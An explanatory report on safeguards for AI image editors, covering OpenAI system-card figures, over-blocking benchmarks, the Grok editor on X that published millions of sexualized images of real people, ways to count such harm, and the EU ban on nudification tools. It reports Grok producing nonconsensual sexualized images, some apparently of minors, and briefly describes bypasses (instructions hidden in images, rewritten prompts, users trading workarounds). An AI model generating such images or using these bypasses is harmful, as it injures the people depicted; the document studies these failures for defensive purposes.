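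OpenAI tuned the classifier that looks for children in uploaded photos to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it recognized 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults, and 20% of the images it labelled as children were something else. In a product whose customers mostly upload photos of adults, a larger share of the classifier's "child" labels would be wrong.

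This is the right direction to err in, but some young-looking adults may be unable to edit their own portraits. OpenAI doesn't break the results down by ethnicity or disability. A company that makes a photo editor should therefore test the check on a varied set of adult portraits before release and give adults a way to appeal.

The scores depend on both the threshold and what OpenAI counts as unsafe. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, described a shift in 2025 from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm. If a supplier narrows its definition of harm, both scores can rise even if the images don't change.

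### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much each layer contributed. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had an AI grader judge every image ten times. The standard mode generates an image directly, while the thinking mode reasons about the request first and tries to turn harmful requests into safe images.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
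|---|---|---|
| Images made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images that both missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe results overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two modes have similar results in the last row, but for different reasons. The thinking mode makes fewer forbidden images, but the filters miss a larger share of them. If a company replaced the supplier's filters with its own, the safety of its product would depend heavily on which mode it had chosen.

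The prompt check helps much less with harm the user didn't ask for, such as the change to Elizabeth Laraki's blouse. In standard mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 of the 685 forbidden images, more than three times as many as the two checks together missed.

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 reports unsafe rates of 1.09% for the Sunburst model and 1.41% for Flare, somewhat lower than the 1.64% for Images 2.0. But OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. Some categories had few prompts. Sunburst's rate for extremism was 0%, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0, but the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which 2.56% is a single image. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be nearly 8% after 39 tests with no unsafe images.

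Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card gives a score for over-blocking. OpenAI measured it in 2025, so a buyer could reasonably ask for the current figure. Buyers also can't compare the unsafe rates in these two cards with those from 2025, because OpenAI changed both the test prompts and the way it judges harm.

### Outside measurements of over-blocking

A feature team can borrow the design of *OVERT*, the 2025 benchmark that found FLUX1.1 Pro refusing many harmless prompts. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful and 1,785 harmful ones, so it measures how often the same models refuse harmless prompts and accept harmful ones. *OVERT* also tested rewriting the harmless prompts to get them past the filters, which reduced refusals but often changed what the prompts meant.

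A count of refusals misses requests that the software quietly alters. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 comparison of AI models, gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a safe rate of 40% on a benchmark of risky prompts. Google's model tended to modify the prompt and produce a milder image, while Seedream either blocked the request or let a very harmful image through. A milder image is often the better response to a harmful prompt, but for a war photographer's storyboard it is over-blocking, even though the customer gets an image. The safe rates don't show how often this happens to legitimate requests.

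A team should therefore have people compare each result with the request and record whether the software returned what the customer asked for, refused, or returned something noticeably different.

Developers' complaints suggest where to look for problems. *API Issue* is the forum thread about requests that ChatGPT accepts but the developer interface refuses. The developer had chosen the less restrictive moderation setting and asked for six images, but got none because a check on the output classed them as sexual. ChatGPT may have rewritten the prompt first, or the two services may filter differently. The thread doesn't contain enough information to tell which. It also can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, since people whose requests work rarely post about them.

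### What the buyer controls and what it owes

OpenAI says its default moderation setting limits some content that may be unsuitable for young people. A company that lets teenagers use its product would need a strong reason to choose "low" instead. A company that serves adult illustrators might choose it, but should first measure how often each setting blocks acceptable content and how often it allows harmful content.

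Otherwise, the buyer can only make the system stricter. It can add its own filters, limit uploads or remove the text box, but it can't approve an image that OpenAI has blocked. Adding a filter also increases the number of ordinary requests that are wrongly refused. If OpenAI's safeguards wrongly refuse 0.7% of these requests and the buyer's filter refuses 2% of the rest, together they refuse about 2.7%.

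OpenAI advises developers not to automatically resend a blocked request unchanged. This matters for safety as well as cost, because each attempt gives a harmful image another chance to get through. If a prompt always produced a forbidden image and the filters independently missed each one 3.9% of the time, the chance of at least one getting through in ten attempts would be about a third.

OpenAI also recommends showing customers a generic message and keeping the reason for the block in the company's logs. The company can still use the reason to choose a more helpful message. "Try a different photo" is more useful than "request failed" and reveals little to someone trying to get around the filter. The software should also count the images it receives, since the forum thread describes requests that returned fewer images than the developer asked for, with no error.

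OpenAI's usage policies apply to everything a buyer's customers upload and make. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 list convincing fakes of real people, including sexual and political ones, as examples of violations. Some developers must verify their organization before they can use the image models. Sending the optional identifier for each user is also in a company's own interest, because without it OpenAI may not be able to tell one abusive customer from everyone else using the product.

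### What the supplier's scores leave out

OpenAI tests for broad categories of harm across many possible uses, but it can't know that one buyer's customers are surgeons who need anatomical drawings, or that another's are schoolchildren. Some filters may also surprise a buyer. For example, OpenAI checks every image for biological information that could help someone make a dangerous substance, so a company that makes science posters should test ordinary laboratory diagrams.

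Hidden instructions can change the results for every customer. A team might add "keep the person's body and skin unchanged" to each request to protect the person in the photo, but those words could make a filter more likely to flag the request. The team can only find this out by testing with the finished instructions in place.

OpenAI included uploaded photos in some of its 2025 tests, but the cards for Images 2.0, Images 2.5 and the 2025 model don't report separate results for tight crops, old family photos or pictures of people in swimwear. They don't report results by language either, and the mixed-language prompts in *Going PLACES* showed that an English score may be a poor guide to results in other markets.

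Measurements of who appears in images may not carry over to the next model. In 2025 OpenAI reported that 67% of the individuals its model drew from unspecified prompts were white. In Balestri's later test of GPT Image 1.5, the figure was 96.9%. Differences in prompts and classification methods may explain part of the gap, but a team that had relied on the 2025 figure would have expected much more variety. OpenAI also scored the 2025 model at 97% for drawing the expected people in historical and similar scenes, up from 92% for DALL-E 3. The remaining 3% error rate would exceed the 1% limit suggested for Gemini's historical scenes.

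In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues from Microsoft's red team advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, and to attack the whole system instead of the model alone. One model they tested resisted harmful requests in typed text but complied when the instructions were inside an image. A photo editor that accepts posters and screenshots could have the same weakness.

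In another case, an outdated media library in a video-processing product could have let an attacker reach internal systems, a flaw that no test of image safety would find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against treating red teaming as a benchmark, because benchmarks measure harms already defined, while red-teamers look for new ones in a particular product. The lessons come from experience and don't include error rates, so they are most useful for deciding where to look.

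### When the model or its filters change

OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 eight weeks later, in November. Images 2.6 can also make short animations, and a team that has tested its filters only on still images shouldn't assume that they work on animations.

A buyer can partly control when its model changes. OpenAI's *Create image*, a reference page for developers, lists dated versions of Images 2.0 and 2.5 as well as undated names. It also lists "chatgpt-image-latest", which presumably changes when OpenAI updates ChatGPT. A live product should use a dated version where one exists, so the team can test a replacement before customers get it. The team will still have to switch eventually, because OpenAI shuts old models down; it ran gpt-image-1 for 18 months.

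The filters can change even when a company keeps using the same version of a model. In the forum thread *DALL-E API*, developers complained that DALL-E 2 and 3 had begun to reject innocent prompts. They suspected that OpenAI had applied gpt-image-1's filter to the older models. OpenAI's account is missing, but the suspicion is plausible because a supplier can change a filter without renaming the model.

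A short acceptance test can cover both kinds of change. The team sends the same requests through the old and new versions of the complete feature, and reviewers judge the results without knowing which version made them. The sizes and limits here are illustrative.

| Part of the test | Size | Accept the new version if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, including uploaded photos | 2,000 requests | Refusals and unwanted alterations each rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points |
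| The most severe unprompted harms in the hazard analysis | 3,000 requests | None occurs |
| Attempts at misuse by testers | 300 attempts | None produces a severe harm, and no more succeed overall than before |
| Ordinary requests in each supported language | 500 per language | No language has clearly more refusals or harmful results than before |
| Blocked requests, missing images and exports | 50 cases | The software handles each correctly and keeps the marks of origin |

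If the supplier is about to retire the old model and the new one fails, the team should narrow or switch off the affected function. It should not relax its limit on severe harm to meet a supplier's deadline.

The paired design makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that, of the 2,000 ordinary requests, the new version refuses 30 that the old one accepted and accepts 12 that the old one refused. Refusals have risen by 18, or 0.9 percentage points, which is over the limit. If the versions were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur only about 0.8% of the time. The team can then read those 42 requests to find out what changed.

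OpenAI lists medium-quality square images from GPT Image 2 at 5.3 cents each, so 20,000 would cost about $1,060. Reviewers will cost much more, but they can concentrate on the severe hazards, the results that differ between versions, and a random sample of the rest.

To catch an unannounced change, the team can also send a random sample of 200 ordinary requests through the feature every week. If the feature normally refuses 1% of them, an alarm set at six refusals will go off by mistake in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the refusal rate jumps to 5%, the alarm will go off in the first week about 94% of the time. A rise in rare harms is much harder to notice with only 200 images, so the team should rerun the tests for severe harm on a schedule, even when the supplier hasn't announced a change.

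## Grok's image editor and the counting of harm in use

Elon Musk's companies controlled nearly everything that users of the chatbot Grok saw, while a company that rents OpenAI's image model controls only part of what its users see. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, built Grok and owned X, the social network where Grok's images appeared. In late December 2025, X let people use Grok to edit photos that others had posted. Within about two weeks, Grok's account had published millions of sexualized images, which outsiders could count because they were public.

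### An editor for anyone's photo

According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user could hover over a picture on X, click "Edit Image", type a change and get the result in seconds. Musk promoted the button on December 25 with a video of someone adding two children to a photo of a couple. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the edited pictures appeared as replies. A user could also mention Grok's account under somebody's post to request a change, and the account would publish the new picture there.

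Grok let users edit any picture posted on X, whereas most photo editors require the user to find and upload a file. The picture usually belonged to someone else. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those were written by someone other than the original post's author. These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

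X turned on Grok's image editor by default, without asking permission from the person in the picture or the person who had posted it. It offered no way to opt out and sent no notice when someone edited a photo. OpenAI's Sora app had at least asked living people to record a cameo before others could use their faces. X could have first let people edit only pictures they had posted themselves. They could still have altered group photos and pictures of other people's children, but a stranger couldn't have altered a woman's selfie with a one-sentence prompt.

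Instant publication made the harm worse. A private editor lets the user see the result before deciding whether to share it, but on X the output was public by default, as AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out. A woman's followers could see a fake picture of her under her own post before she did. Removal was also slow and incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that pictures stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X took down the posts.

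The company had reason to expect this. In August 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America had asked regulators to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's separate app for images and video. Winters (2026) writes in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* that the app then made it somewhat difficult to use real photos. The version on X made it easier. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, so a tester could have discovered the problem before release without special skill.

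The feature spread quickly after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise.

### From 20,000 pictures to three million

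The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly. The sample covered December 29 to January 8. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image looked like a photo, whether it was sexualized and how old the person seemed. People then checked the images that appeared to show children.

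The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. CCDH classed 12,995 pictures in the sample as sexualized, of which 101 probably showed children. With 4.62 million images in total, each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X:

- 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images
- 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualized images of children

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. For a rare event, a 95% interval is roughly the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. The square root of 101 is about 10, so the interval runs from 81 to 121 pictures in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that there were "at least" 23,000, but that figure is the middle of the range.

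The sampling error for all sexualized images is tiny, about 0.7 percentage points either way, or 30,000 images. Labelling errors matter more. Red Hot Cyber gives the software an F1 score of 95%. The true number of sexualized images depends on precision and recall separately:

number flagged × precision / recall.

If precision and recall are equal, the software's false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimate of 65% is right. But a precision of 99% and a recall of 91% also give an F1 of about 95%, and the true share would be about 70%. With the two figures reversed, it would be about 60%. The total could therefore be from 2.8 to 3.3 million, a range about eight times as wide as the one from sampling alone.

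CCDH estimated the number of sexualized images, which by its definition included pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear. It didn't look at the prompts, so the estimate isn't a count of people whom Grok undressed without consent. Some of the three million pictures may show invented people, or users who asked for a picture of themselves. The definition also leaves out some violations. AI Forensics gives the example of a picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

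### Why the other counts differ

For a separate estimate in The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's pictures through one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to label 20,000 images for people in minimal clothing. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) describes a third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. The next five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

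| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexualized, photorealistic image | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Women in sexualized images | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Oh | One day's posts | Early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

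These shares are compatible, given the different definitions and dates. In all four counts, sexualized images made up a large part of what Grok published, which matters most when deciding whether to switch a feature off.

The counts of children are harder to reconcile. Bouchaud found that about 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A manual check found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing, compared with CCDH's 101 in a sample of the same size. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it must come from differences in dates, collection methods, or judgments about age and clothing. Bouchaud also warns against generalizing beyond the images collected.

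The count also depends greatly on where a researcher looks. CCDH's total works out to 190 sexualized images a minute. The software company Copyleaks looked only at Grok's public photo tab and saw about one nonconsensual image a minute, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*.

One study came closer to measuring consent by reading the requests. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. This supports the view that most of the sexualized pictures harmed someone, but the sample is small and counts requests rather than finished pictures.

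### The repairs in January and later

X changed the feature in several steps, all after the harm had become public:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What it could stop | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9, depending on the report | Only paying users could get images from Grok's account on X | Requests from everyone else | Requests from paying users, the Grok tab on X and the separate app |
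| January 14 | Grok's account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Public edits that put someone in a bikini | Tight clothing that the rule didn't cover, and the separate app and website |
| January 14 | Regional blocks on images of real people in bikinis or underwear, wherever such images are illegal | Requests on X from those places | Requests from elsewhere, even if the person pictured lives in a blocked region |
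| Later | An option to stop Grok's account from changing a picture | Requests that tag the account | Other ways of editing the same picture with Grok |

The paywall removed a large part of the traffic. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The argument for the paywall was that a payment card makes an abuser easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying someone afterwards doesn't limit what the model will make. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, said that many of the accounts harassing her were already verified.

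X had restricted Grok's public account, where everyone could see the harm. NBC News checked on January 9 and found that the account had largely stopped making sexualized images of identifiable people, but the Grok tab on X and the separate app still made them, and neither required payment.

DW reported that X's safety team announced the next two changes together on January 14. The limit on editing real people was the first change to restrict what the pictures showed instead of who could request them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule that lists types of clothing will always have gaps like this. Comparing how much of the body is exposed before and after the edit, as suggested for the portrait button, would cover both bikinis and leotards.

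X added the option to block edits last and did not announce it. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* says users noticed it in the iPhone app. According to The Verge's *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, X promises in the small print only to stop people from tagging Grok's account. The person who posts a picture also has to set the option, and someone who appears in another person's photo has no setting to change.

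### Tests after the fixes

AI Forensics reported that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by January 13 and 14. It's hard to say what caused the drop, since most of it came before X announced its limit on editing real people. The paywall had changed who was requesting images, governments had begun investigating, and xAI may have adjusted its filters without announcing it.

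For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested whether Grok would still make sexualized images by asking it to alter photos of people, often stating that the person had not consented. The photos showed fully clothed colleagues and friends, according to TechStory. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

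The failure rate fell from 82% to 67% between rounds, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The rates also can't be compared with those from AI Forensics, because the reporters measured how often the safeguard failed when they deliberately asked for forbidden pictures, while AI Forensics measured what people were getting in public. A safeguard can fail most direct tests while the public numbers drop, because fewer people ask or because they move to a private app.

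The problem had shrunk by spring but persisted. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* found dozens of sexualized AI images of real women that users had posted to X over a month. That is far fewer than millions, but it is a minimum, because NBC News was looking for examples. In June, journalists found sexualized fakes of famous women on Grok's own website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the pictures disappeared after the journalists asked about them.

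### The company's explanation

On January 2 or 3, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The account belongs to a chatbot, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI had reached that conclusion. The company's later statements put more blame on users. After two American states sued in November 2026, it said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*) and that users had deliberately got around its safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

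xAI also sued some of those users. In July it brought a case against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleged that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, as Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, called it the first such case. In August, gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) described a second, against an Arkansas photographer accused of using pictures of his young clients.

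Deliberate evasion of the safeguards can't explain most of what happened in the first days, when direct requests worked. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection came from about 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each. That average could hide a few very active accounts, but it looks more like casual use by many people than persistent effort by a few. Some users did set out to defeat the safeguards, and Virginia's complaint alleges that people openly traded ways around them and that the companies were slow to respond.

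Suing a user is a reasonable response to a serious crime and may deter others. But a lawsuit comes too late for the child in the picture, and no company can sue thousands of people one at a time, so the safeguard had to work before Grok made the image.

Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing Grok's major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or roughly 28 to 42 million for each team member. Two or three people could hardly have tested each new feature, reviewed samples of its output and answered complaints, although the team's size alone doesn't prove neglect, since software does most of the checking at any large company. Vergnolle also found that X's yearly risk reports did not assess Grok, so X apparently left its own image generator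 out of its formal analysis of the network's risks.

### Measuring prevalence from a company's own logs

Outsiders had to infer the harm from public posts. A company can measure it better because it has the prompt, the original photo and the private results. It can tell whether a user asked for nudity and whether the edit removed clothing, and it can count harm in an app that researchers can't observe. It can't always tell whether the person pictured agreed, but it can check whether the photo came from someone else's account.

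The basic measurement is the share of outputs in a random sample that are harmful. The software selects outputs at random as the model generates them, before filter scores or complaints can influence the selection. Reviewers then label each output against written definitions, and at least two people review each doubtful case. A team should count harmful outputs that users saw separately from those the filter blocked. It should also get legal advice on handling possible child abuse material before anyone opens a file, and tell customers that people may review their pictures.

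For a rare harm, the precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful outputs the reviewers find. The margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. CCDH's 101 pictures of children gave a margin of about 20%. If 60 outputs in every 100,000 are harmful, a team would have to review about 160,000 outputs to get the same margin.

Reviewing more of the suspicious outputs reduces the work. Take a feature with a million outputs, of which software rates 10,000 as risky:

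| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated risky | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 500 |
| All others | 990,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 99 |

The estimate is 599 harmful outputs, or about 60 per 100,000, with a margin of roughly 28%. A simple random sample of 22,000 would have a margin of about 54%. The second group is essential even though it yields almost no harmful outputs, because without it the team would count only the kinds of harm its software already recognizes. Here, it would miss about a sixth of the total.

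The team should record the number of harmful outputs as well as their share of the total. Between late December and early January, Grok's total output rose fourteenfold, so even a constant share would have meant fourteen times as many harmful pictures. If paying users behave like everyone else, a paywall cuts the number of harmful pictures without changing the share.

### Why user reports undercount

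Reports are cheaper to count than random samples. The usual figure is

reports per million uses = 1,000,000 × reports / uses.

How often people complain about a feature can be very different from how often it harms someone. X did not notify people when others edited their photos, so many of them may never have found out. Someone without an account might not know where to complain. A fake made in the private app might circulate among classmates for weeks before its subject hears of it. Nolan reports that many victims said X had not answered their complaints, and people who expect no answer have little reason to complain again. St. Clair said that X removed her paid verification after she spoke out.

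Reports can rise even when harm falls. If a feature produces 600 harmful pictures per million uses, and the people shown in them discover 20% of the pictures and report 10% of those, the company receives 12 reports per million uses. The company might then halve the number of harmful pictures to 300, start notifying the people shown, and add a simple reporting form. If people now discover 60% of the pictures and report 25% of those, reports rise to 45 per million uses. A manager who watched only the reports would think the safer version was nearly four times as bad.

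Reviewing a random sample of outputs lets the team estimate how much harm goes unreported. If reviewers find 60 harmful outputs in the sample and people had reported three of them, the reporting rate is about 5%, though with only three reports the real rate could easily be 2% or 12%. Several people may report the same famous picture, so the team should count pictures and complaints separately.

Reports are still useful for finding new kinds of harm and checking how quickly the company acts. Engadget notes that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15, at least a week after Grok made them. A company could track the median and longest times from report to removal, including the removal of copies and direct links.

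### Comparing groups chosen at random

To learn whether a safeguard works, a team needs to know what would have happened without it. Comparing January with December can't show this for Grok, because the users, news coverage and rules all changed at once. Comparing paying users with non-paying ones doesn't work either, since people who pay for a feature may use it differently.

A staged release offers a better way to measure harm. As the team widens access, it randomly assigns each account to one of two versions and keeps it there, so news events and fashions affect both groups about equally. Both versions should include every safeguard that the team already believes is necessary against severe harm. It would be indefensible to let half the users digitally undress strangers to measure the difference. The comparison is for open questions, such as whether a second output filter reduces the number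 of edits that unexpectedly alter someone's body.

Say that both groups have the ordinary filter and one also has the new filter. Reviewers label 100,000 randomly chosen outputs from each group without knowing which group they came from. They find 60 harmful outputs with the ordinary filter and 30 with both. The fall is 30 per 100,000. For rare events in samples of equal size, the standard error of the difference is close to the square root of the two counts added together:

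√(60 + 30) ≈ 9.5.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 18.6, so the 95% interval for the fall is about 11 to 49 per 100,000. The interval doesn't include zero, so the new filter probably helps. The best estimate is that it halves the harm, but the data are consistent with a reduction of about 23% to 68%. At ten million outputs a month, the filter would prevent about 3,000 harmful ones, with a 95% interval of about 1,100 to 4,900.

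The calculation treats every output as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if a few people make many harmful pictures. If this doubled the variance, the interval would widen to about 4 to 56. The team should calculate the uncertainty by account, because it assigned accounts and not pictures. For each group, it should also report the number of ordinary requests refused or altered and the number of harmful outputs per 1,000 people assigned. A filter that annoys customers can reduce harmless use, which can raise the harmful share even if the number of harmful pictures has fallen.

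On a social network, the two groups can affect each other. The Guardian described users coaching one another. Someone whose version blocks a request could also ask a friend in the other group or switch to a separate app. The team should therefore count harm across every product that runs the same model. If X had measured only its public account on January 9, it would have missed what NBC News found that morning in the Grok tab and the app.

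A small first stage also won't show what happens once a practice becomes popular, as it did after Musk's post. The team can widen access from 1% of accounts to 5% and then 25%, repeat the count at each step, and set an alarm for sudden jumps in use. It should decide in advance that one confirmed case of severe harm stops the expansion, and give someone on duty the authority to switch the feature off that day.

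## Laws that require safeguards before release

X restricted Grok's image editor only after users had made millions of sexualized pictures with it. Laws in Europe and the United States now give companies reasons to act sooner. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI tools that can easily make fake intimate pictures of real people and lack adequate safeguards. Older laws in the EU and the UK require some online services to assess the risks of a new feature before launching it. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon are using consumer-protection law against companies they accuse of making misleading claims about safety.

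### What the European ban covers

The EU created the ban by amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Two new points in Article 5(1) apply to anyone who puts an AI system on the European market or uses one there professionally:

- **Point (ba)** bans systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
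- **Point (bb)** bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. The exception is where national law allows a "without right" defence, for example for police investigating a crime.

The law's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, make the first ban fairly narrow. "Intimate parts" means mainly the genitals, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Applied to outputs like those in earlier cases, the ban works out roughly as follows:

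| Output | Does point (ba) cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude with a colleague's face, made without her consent | Yes | It shows an identifiable person's intimate parts |
| Sexually explicit audio in a cloned voice, made without the speaker's consent | Yes | The ban includes audio |
| A stranger's selfie edited to put her in a bikini | No | Her intimate parts are covered |
| Elizabeth Laraki's portrait with the blouse unbuttoned | No | Her intimate parts are covered |
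| A cartoonish nude of a politician | No | The body isn't realistic |
| A realistic nude of an invented person | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| A new background behind an existing nude photo | No | The edit exposes nothing more |

Grok caused the largest wave of public attention to sexualized deepfakes, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an explainer from the German news site netzpolitik.org. The bikini example matters most because the estimate of three million sexualized images included any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear, so an unknown but probably large share would fall outside point (ba). A team that wants to protect the people in its customers' photos needs a stricter rule than the law, such as the before-and-after comparison suggested for the portrait button.

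### When a general image tool breaks the ban

An app built to undress people without their consent is illegal whatever filters it has. A general image tool breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can get that output without significant technical modification.
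3. The tool lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

A team can therefore comply by narrowing the feature or by filtering it. A button that extends a portrait only with scenery is unlikely to meet the first condition. A photo editor with an open text box may well meet the first two, so its legality depends on its safeguards.

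Someone who uses a tool professionally breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making forbidden material, and the recitals exclude accidents. The conditions for the company that releases the tool don't mention the user's purpose. If a feature repeatedly drew bare breasts when customers extended cropped portraits, the company could apparently be in breach even if no customer asked for nudity.

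The recitals name these possible measures:

- data cleaning and refusal training;
- safe prompt design and output controls;
- checks on prompts while the system runs;
- software that classifies and filters content;
- restrictions on use;
- detection of abuse;
- a way for people to report material and have the company act on it.

A company that rents its model can't clean the training data or train the model to refuse, so it depends on its supplier for the first item. It can do at least part of every other item itself.

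Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. The word "demonstrably" gives a team a reason to keep dated records of its tests on the finished feature. The supplier's test results would be weaker evidence because they don't cover that feature.

Thorn warns that testing for child sexual abuse material may itself be illegal, but the recitals list legitimate red teaming to check compliance among the activities that the "without right" defence can cover. The defence has to exist in national law, however, so a team still needs a lawyer in each country where it tests.

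### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. A small company with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces at most €700,000. A company with a turnover of €60 million, just too large to count as medium-sized, faces up to €35 million.

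The ban also applies to developers outside the EU who offer their tools to people there, and national authorities can take unsafe products off the market, Euronews (2026) reports. These authorities supervise most features, but the Commission's AI Office handles systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and systems built into the largest platforms. The AI Office would presumably supervise Google's Gemini app, while a national regulator would usually supervise a photo editor that runs on a model licensed from OpenAI. In Germany, that regulator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on AI, according to Köver.

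### How clear the standard is

The main criticism of the ban is that a team can't tell in advance how good its safeguards have to be. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". The amendment makes clear that these systems can be illegal but sets no acceptable failure rate.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden output, but the recital accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. "Reproducible" is also vague. If a prompt produces a forbidden picture in 1% of attempts, a regulator could call that result either reproducible or rare, though someone who tries the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

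Comparing a tool with the state of the art helps only a little. Köver cites the prompt blocks used by OpenAI and Google as examples of safeguards, but notes that people can get around them. If even the best protection sometimes fails, a smaller company doesn't know how much weaker its own is allowed to be.

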